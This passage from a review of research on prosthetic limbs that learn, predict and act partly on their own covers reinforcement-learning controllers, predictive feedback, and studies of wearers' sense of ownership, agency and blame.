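His recordings also show the limits of the forecasts. In the circuit with the fewest switches, they did not appear to anticipate a movement until he had begun it, so the software was smoothing a movement under way more than predicting what he wanted next. It also kept learning from paths that it had helped to steer. In a separate test, in which he steered the arm between set points with a joystick, the damping helped keep this feedback loop stable over 50 assisted circuits. In the maze, the forecasts sometimes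 varied wildly, and the method included no measure of whether a path was good.

### Reward: a goal in the full sense

An arm needs some measure of good and bad to have a goal, and none of the controllers described so far has one. Pilarski and colleagues class all three as adaptive rather than goal-seeking. Autonomous switching comes closest to goal-seeking because it learns from whether the user accepts its switches, but it applies a fixed rule to a forecast rather than choosing actions to increase acceptance.

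This difference affects when the arm should switch. Suppose a correct switch saves the user one manual switch and a wrong one adds four. An arm trying to minimise the user's switching should act only if the probability $p$ of being right satisfies $p > 4(1-p)$, which means $p > 0.8$. The threshold of 0.3 used by Edwards and colleagues is not directly comparable with 0.8, since the forecast starts at zero and lags behind the true probability during learning. But they set it by trial and then left it fixed, so the arm would switch just as readily if a wrong switch added eight manual switches instead of four. A reward that counted the user's corrections would let the arm learn to switch less readily in that case.

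Reward-trained control replaces $Z$ with a reward and uses the error $\delta$ to change how the software acts. A positive error means things went better than expected, so the software makes its last action more likely in that situation. In experiments published in 2011 and 2013, Pilarski's group used both preset rewards and rewards given by a person to train a controller for several joints of a robotic arm at once. The BLINC Lab's *AI Applied to Transforming the Science and Art of Prosthetic Restoration* counts this work among the first published approaches to letting users continually train an upper-limb controller by reinforcement learning. According to Pilarski and colleagues, the person and the arm gradually refined the movement together. The people giving approval knew the arm was learning from it.

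Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) studied the same person steering a myoelectric arm and rewarding it simultaneously. They found that this could increase what the person and the arm can do together, but that mental demands might rise to match. The user would have to move the arm, judge how it is moving and report the judgment, all at once. Giving the reward also takes up some of the few signals the user can send. Pilarski and colleagues leave open whether this kind of goal-seeking has merit in daily life.

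The bolder claim, that an arm can pursue goals, has the least evidence. The measured reductions in switching and time come from arms that predict. Trials of arms that pursue a reward show that such training can work, though it takes some attention. None of these experiments compared a predictive arm with a goal-seeking one on the same task.

### Forecasts sent to the user

An arm can also help by signalling a forecast to its user, even if the forecast doesn't control anything. In a 2014 experiment by Parker and others in the group, the user wore an extra robotic arm and swept it back and forth in a confined space, trying to get close to the walls without touching them. The user also wore a blindfold and noise-cancelling headphones, so the arm's feedback was the only source of information. The arm gave no feedback in some trials, signalled contact with a wall in others, and in others gave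 a signal proportional to a learned forecast of contact.

The experimenters measured the current drawn by the motors, which rises when the arm pushes against a wall. The motors drew much less current with the forecasts than with contact signals, and the user completed more sweeps. Forecasts leave time to slow down before a collision, which contact signals come too late to prevent.

Pilarski and colleagues count this as a gain from giving the arm more agency, but they also report that the user did not know which kind of feedback the arm was giving. The benefit therefore did not depend on thinking of the arm as a learner, let alone as something with goals. This supports the proposal about how to build arms more than the one about how to think of them. The size of the benefit is also hard to generalize to ordinary use, because the user was blindfolded and most wearers can see a wall coming.

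Parker, Edwards and Pilarski returned to predictive feedback in a 2019 conference paper, which is also a chapter of Parker's thesis. Parker presents the thesis's feedback experiments as the first to show that a machine can learn, in real time, to give useful feedback to a prosthesis user. A later experiment in the thesis compared direct and predictive feedback, tracking where people looked as they moved cups with a simulated prosthesis.

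### A goal-seeking tuner for a commercial knee

The most recent trial with an explicit reward took place outside Alberta and used a prosthetic leg. In *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*, Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust the Power Knee, made by the Icelandic company Össur. Prosthetists normally tune such devices by watching the person walk. Tuning one powered knee and ankle this way took up to five hours.

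The learning program did not drive the knee directly. It adjusted four settings that prosthetists already use, such as how far the knee bends as the leg swings, and left the manufacturer's controller to do the rest. Every six strides it changed the settings and received a reward

$$r = -\left(\lVert\vec{\varepsilon}\rVert^2 + 0.3\,\lVert\Delta\vec{c}\rVert^2\right)$$

where $\vec{\varepsilon}$ holds the scaled differences between four measured knee angles and their targets, and $\Delta\vec{c}$ the changes to the settings. The program therefore tries to match the target gait without large adjustments.

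One person first walked on a treadmill while the program tried random changes, which gave it 150 examples to learn from. Three others then walked back and forth on a five-metre walkway, one of them in two trials with different targets. None of the four had an amputation, and the three on the walkway wore the knee on an adapter. In all four walkway trials, the program reached the target, taking 8 to 18 adjustments and 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking. The errors in the four knee angles fell by 64 to 90 percent on average. One participant stumbled early in both of his trials, but nobody fell.

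This is goal-seeking in the Alberta group's sense, and it works on a device already on the market, but it is not yet a partner that learns its wearer's goals. The researchers chose the target angles, and the wearer did not signal approval or disapproval. The program was set to relearn from the new user only after twelve adjustments, and only one of the four trials lasted that long. In the other three, it tuned the knee using only what it had learned from someone else. Liu and colleagues judged success by whether the program reached a prescribed gait, not by whether that gait was best for the wearer, so a trial could count as a success even if the wearer disliked the result.

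## What wearers feel when the limb acts on its own

An arm that chooses some of its own movements will sometimes move without a direct command from its wearer, and Pilarski and colleagues describe it as an open concern whether people will accept this. Users in the trials of autonomous switching learned to anticipate many of the arm's switches, but a person can expect a movement without feeling that they made it.

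### Ownership, sense of agency and embodiment

Schofield and colleagues define embodiment as the combined experience of owning and controlling a body and its parts. They divide it into three feelings, which researchers measure in different ways.

| Feeling | What the person experiences | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Self-location | My body is here | Pointing to one's own hand with closed eyes |
| Ownership | This limb is part of me | Questionnaires; changes in skin conductance and hand temperature |
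| Sense of agency | I caused that movement | Questionnaires; judging the time between an action and its result |

A person can have a sense of ownership without a sense of agency, or the reverse. When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient still feels that the arm is theirs but does not feel that they raised it. Someone moving a cursor across a screen feels agency over the cursor but does not feel that they own it. If a prosthesis moves by itself, the wearer might likewise feel that the limb is theirs but not that they moved it.

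The standard experiment on ownership is the rubber hand illusion. An experimenter hides the participant's real hand, puts a rubber one in view, and strokes both at the same time. Participants report that the rubber hand feels like part of their body, and when they close their eyes and point to their real hand, they point too close to the rubber one. The illusion weakens if the two hands are stroked at different times, so ownership seems to depend on a match between what people see and what they feel.

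People have a sense of agency, the feeling that they caused a movement, when the movement looks and feels the way their brain predicted. They also tend to judge the action and its result as closer together in time than they really were, an effect known as intentional binding. On this theory, wearers are less likely to feel agency over an uncommanded movement because they have sent no command from which to predict it. The best substitute for that command is an accurate expectation of what the arm is about to do.

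People with amputations can come to feel that a prosthesis is part of them. Schofield and colleagues describe experiments with people who had undergone targeted reinnervation, the nerve-rerouting surgery. After it, a touch elsewhere on the body can feel like a touch on the missing hand. When these people felt a touch while seeing something touch the prosthetic hand, they developed a strong sense of ownership. Vibrating the muscles that had received the rerouted nerves made them feel the missing hand move, and if they saw the prosthesis move at the same time, they felt a sense of agency. In a longer trial, ownership grew only when the feedback came at the right time and in the right place. But the arms in these experiments followed their wearers' commands, so the results don't show how wearers feel when an arm acts by itself.

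### The split-brain conjecture

Pilarski and colleagues looked for an answer in research on split-brain patients. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. The left half, which produces most speech, controls the right hand, and the right half controls the left hand.

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga recounts an experiment in which a patient's left hemisphere saw a picture of a chicken claw while the right hemisphere saw snow. The patient then chose related pictures from a table, picking a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. When asked why, the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not seen the snow, so it had no access to the real reason for choosing the shovel. Gazzaniga hypothesizes that the left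 hemisphere acts as an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for a person's behaviour from whatever information it has.

Pilarski and colleagues suggest that the same process might lead a person with an amputation to perceive the arm's actions as their own. They add that the arm would probably have to send back some feeling, though a substitute for natural touch might be enough. Split-brain patients rarely notice that anything is missing because the interpreter no longer receives the signals that would reveal the gap. After an amputation, the interpreter still receives signals that sensation has been lost.

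This is a conjecture, and Pilarski and colleagues offer no test of it with a prosthesis. A split-brain patient's left hand is alive and has been part of the body since birth, while a wearer knows that the arm contains motors and software. Explaining an action afterwards is also different from feeling that one caused it. If the interpreter did work this way, it could also hinder a learning arm. The patient's story about the shed was false, and a wearer who found similar reasons for the arm's mistakes would be less likely to make the corrections the arm needs to learn.

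Mathewson and colleagues dropped the comparison from the 2022 version without giving a reason. In that version, they say that people often expect machines to work as fixed mechanisms. If so, wearers may be slow to regard an arm's decisions as their own.

### A partner that feels like oneself

Treating the arm as a separate partner conflicts with feeling it as part of oneself, and the usual questionnaires reflect this conflict. Researchers assess the sense of agency partly by asking whether the device seemed to move on its own, and they treat a yes as a sign of a weaker sense of agency. A wearer who thought of the arm as a partner with its own goals would have good reason to answer yes.

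Schofield and colleagues base their case for embodied cooperation on self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for good results and blame bad ones on something outside oneself. This bias helps explain why people blame autonomous machines so much. The machines' errors also frustrate people, and frustration strengthens the bias, so people blame the machine even more for the next error. Schofield and colleagues call this the "blame cycle".

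Schofield and colleagues call an interaction forgiving when the user tolerates the machine's errors as they would their own body's. Someone who knocks over a glass may be annoyed, but seldom concludes that the hand is unreliable and stops using it. Schofield and colleagues expect users to be as tolerant of a prosthesis if they feel that the limb and its actions are their own. They also point to signs that people can be lenient towards machines they see as separate from themselves. In one experiment people were more willing to help a computer that had previously helped them, and in another they liked a social robot better when it made small mistakes.

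The paper is a perspective article with no new data, and its evidence about blame comes mostly from software and robots that nobody wears. Some of the research it cites also suggests that embodied cooperation is difficult. Two people acting together can form a joint sense of having caused the result, but this sense weakens when a machine replaces one of them. More autonomy in the machine weakens the sense of agency further, so it tends to erode the feeling that is supposed to make users forgiving. Schofield and colleagues reply that if the machine behaves consistently and gives well-timed feedback, the brain could build a reliable model of the machine's contribution.

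### Help that arrives at the right moment

Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025) tested the timing of robotic assistance in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*. A body-powered prosthesis has no motor. The wearer opens or closes the gripper by pulling a cable with the opposite shoulder, and feels the force of the grip through the same cable. Davis and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a robotic reflex tightens the grip as an object starts to slip, since the wearer would feel that movement too.

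Twenty people without limb differences wore a shoulder harness connected to a motorised cable and controlled a gripper on a screen. In each trial the floor under a virtual object vanished, and the participant had to stop the object's fall as quickly as possible. The width of the gripper's opening was

$$x_o(t) = x_{o,0} - K_p\,x_i(t) - A(t)$$

where $x_{o,0}$ is the starting width, $x_i$ the movement of the shoulder, $K_p$ a fixed scaling factor and $A$ the robot's help. The help began after a set delay, grew steadily to 8 millimetres over 200 milliseconds, and then stayed there. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, for instance, the robot had closed the gripper by 4 millimetres at 300 milliseconds and by the full 8 at 400. That was enough to stop the object even if the participant did nothing. Because the two contributions simply add up, participants could also work against the robot.

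Davis and colleagues tested seven delays, from zero to 600 milliseconds, and a condition without help. People usually take 200 to 300 milliseconds to react to something they see. After 20 trials in each condition, participants rated four statements, including "I was in control of the gripper" and "The gripper seemed to move on its own". Agreement with the second statement counted as a weaker sense of agency.

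Participants felt a stronger sense of agency as the help came closer to their own reaction times, and the help still improved their performance. This held even when they knew they were getting help and noticed they were doing better. In earlier tapping and braking experiments, people may have kept their sense of agency because they mistook the machine's action for their own. Here they could feel the robot through the cable, so it seems that well-timed help can preserve the sense of agency without being completely hidden.

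Waiting for the wearer lets the object slip further, though. The virtual object fell at up to half a metre per second, so each 100 milliseconds of delay could allow up to 5 centimetres of slip. It was also infinitely long, so nobody could drop it. With a real cup, a reflex that waits 200 milliseconds to feel natural might close after the cup has already fallen.

### A forearm that bends by itself

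Participants in the slip experiment still made the same movement as the robot. In *Movement speed of an autonomous prosthetic limb shapes embodiment*, Hapuarachchi, Inoue and colleagues (2026) instead gave people a virtual forearm that bent at the elbow without any command. Nineteen male students without amputations wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a body with a robotic left forearm. A brace kept their real left elbow straight. They moved the upper arm towards a floating ball, and the robotic forearm bent towards the ball once the elbow was close enough for the hand to reach it. Participants could correct the forearm's aim slightly by moving the upper arm.

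The researchers varied only how long the forearm took to bend: 125, 250 or 500 milliseconds, or one, two or four seconds. Each student did two blocks of 15 reaches at each speed. After every block, they rated one statement about the sense of agency (whether the arm's movements seemed to be their own) and one about ownership. They also rated usability and a set of social impressions.

Ownership and the sense of agency were both higher at 500 milliseconds and one second than at either extreme, and usability was highest at one second. An earlier study had found that people take about a second to reach naturally, so a human-like pace may explain the peak. But natural reaching time depends on the target's distance and size, and Hapuarachchi and colleagues did not measure how long these students would have taken to make the same reach themselves.

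The social ratings used a scale designed for robots, with adjectives such as "reliable", "happy" and "scary". The fastest movement caused more discomfort than any movement lasting 500 milliseconds or longer. The slowest made the arm seem less competent than the moderate speeds did. Warmth ratings did not change significantly. At its fastest, the arm felt less like the students' own but did not seem significantly less competent. Users can therefore find a limb capable and still feel that it is foreign, which is a reason not to treat good performance as a sign of embodiment.

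The students also adapted to the arm, taking longer to bring the upper arm towards the ball when the forearm was slow, even though the forearm had not yet started to move. Hapuarachchi and colleagues suggest that embodying the limb may have caused this change. The students may also just have seen little point in hurrying when the forearm would take four seconds to bend.

The forearm was autonomous in every condition, so the experiment shows which speed felt best but not whether an autonomous arm can feel as much like the wearer's own as one the wearer controls. The ball was always visible, and both the student and the arm were moving toward it. Davis and colleagues also gave the robot the same goal as the person. These results therefore suggest that people can feel some authorship of a movement they didn't command when it does what they already want. They provide little evidence of how people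 feel when an arm picks the wrong joint or reaches for the wrong cup.

### Assistants that are still learning

The reflex and the virtual forearm did not learn, but the arms Pilarski proposes would change as people used them. His group has run two studies of how people respond to a device that starts out untrained and improves. In both, the learning part of the device gives warnings but does not move anything.

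In *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021) report a pilot study whose only participant was a member of the research team, because the pandemic prevented them from recruiting anyone else. In a virtual-reality game, he stood in a warm spot to gather heat and had to step away whenever a cold wind blew, roughly every 20 seconds. Filling the heat gauge took almost 27 seconds, and a fifth of a second in the wind could empty it. An assistant learned to forecast the wind and made a hand controller vibrate when the forecast passed a threshold.

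Brenneis and colleagues built two assistants that differed only in how they divided up time. One used finer divisions near the time of a gust, so its forecasts were more accurate but it learned more slowly. When the gusts kept a fixed rhythm, the faster learner began giving useful warnings after the second gust, and the more accurate one only after the sixth or seventh. Over ten sessions the participant played 90 five-minute games, with one of the assistants or with none, and did not know which.

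His scores with the two assistants did not clearly differ, but he nearly always waited for the faster learner's warning before moving and often left before the other's came. He wrote that once he trusted the assistant he could let his mind wander. Sometimes he stayed after a warning to finish filling the gauge. He scored a point this way 14 times, 13 of them with the faster learner. Brenneis and colleagues suggest that early reliability may build trust more than eventual accuracy does, though the faster learner's warnings also came earlier, which gave him more time to stay. Because the study had a single participant, who knew how the assistants worked, the result is a hypothesis for a larger study. If it holds for prostheses, an arm that learns from scratch on its wearer's body will make its worst mistakes early, when they affect trust most.

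Parker's thesis has some evidence on how people who know less about how the system works react to those early mistakes. Sixteen people without limb differences wore a robotic hand on a brace, controlled it with their muscle signals, and tried to carry soft cups across a table without crushing them. They heard a sound when they crushed one. After a first round of 30 movements without warnings, eight got a direct warning, which sounded when the load on the hand's motor passed a lower threshold. The other eight got a predictive warning, which sounded when a learned forecast of that load passed the same threshold. Cameras recorded their movements and gaze, and Parker interviewed them after each round.

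Direct warnings reduced the number of crushed cups much more than predictive ones did, and people who received them finished faster. People with predictive warnings spent a smaller share of each movement grasping and releasing the cup, and generally looked at its pick-up point sooner. Parker reads this as a slight gain in confidence. The gaze result supports this only weakly, because the earlier looks came before people had touched the cup, when the warning could not yet help them. With eight people in each group, it may also reflect chance differences between the groups.

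In the interviews, people with predictive warnings said that the device had failed to warn them at first, but they mostly went on to talk about how it had improved. Parker had expected the early failures to make them suspicious. One participant disliked the warnings but, after learning that they had been adapting, agreed that he or she appreciated this. This suggests, but only weakly, that knowing a device learns can make its errors easier to accept, because the interviewer had suggested the answer, as Parker partly acknowledges.

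People's impressions did not always match what had happened. One participant who received direct warnings, and who had struggled to control the hand, said that every warning had come with a crushed cup, but the recordings showed 13 warnings and 6 crushes. This case shows why questionnaires and interviews are a poor guide to what a limb did, though they are the right way to find out whether it feels like one's own.

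None of the four studies included anyone with an amputation, and only Parker's used a physical robotic hand. Hapuarachchi and colleagues point out that a real prosthesis has weight and pushes and pulls on the residual limb as it moves. In an earlier experiment with shared virtual bodies, feeling a partner's movements as forces strengthened embodiment, so a real arm's motion might strengthen embodiment as well as disturb it. Parker adds that someone with a limb difference would judge the device as something to live with, and might find its learning less novel. No prosthesis users were asked how much they would want an arm to do by itself. The closest question was in Hapuarachchi and colleagues' usability questionnaire, where students with two working arms were asked whether they would like to use the prosthetic arm frequently.

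### Blame and responsibility

Parker's interviews also contain the best example of how people react when a hand does something they did not intend. The hand had no autonomy over its grip, but it sometimes misread muscle signals and closed when the participant wanted it to open. One participant recalled telling it to let go of the cup. Participants who had this trouble spoke of the hand as something separate that acted against them, and they blamed it for lapses in control but rarely for bad warnings. Under the split-brain conjecture, people would instead find reasons to treat the movement as their own. This evidence doesn't rule out the conjecture, since the participants had little practice and no artificial sense of touch, but their reaction fits the blame cycle much better.

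More embodiment might reduce that blame, but it could also misdirect it. Schofield and colleagues note that people with a sense of agency judge themselves responsible for the outcome. They count this as a benefit because it makes users more forgiving. Davis and colleagues also see value in a sense of agency, because research on automation has found that people who lose it take less responsibility and are less prepared to deal with problems.

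But people can feel responsible for an action without being responsible for it. One of the statements in the slip experiment was "I was responsible for stopping the object", but the robot's help alone could have stopped it. A person who agreed might have been taking credit for the robot's work. The same feeling could lead a wearer to accept blame for the limb's mistake. Suppose a slip reflex misreads a handshake and crushes the other person's fingers. If the reflex is well timed, the wearer may feel that they squeezed too hard, although the manufacturer chose when the hand would tighten and by how much.

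Schofield and colleagues say that ethical questions will become more important as people and machines work together more closely. They mention dependence and fair access, but not who should be responsible for a limb's error. The wearer's feelings can't settle that question, because a designer can change them by adjusting a delay. A record of what the wearer commanded and what the arm added would be better evidence. The equation for the gripper shows that a device can distinguish the two even when its wearer can't.
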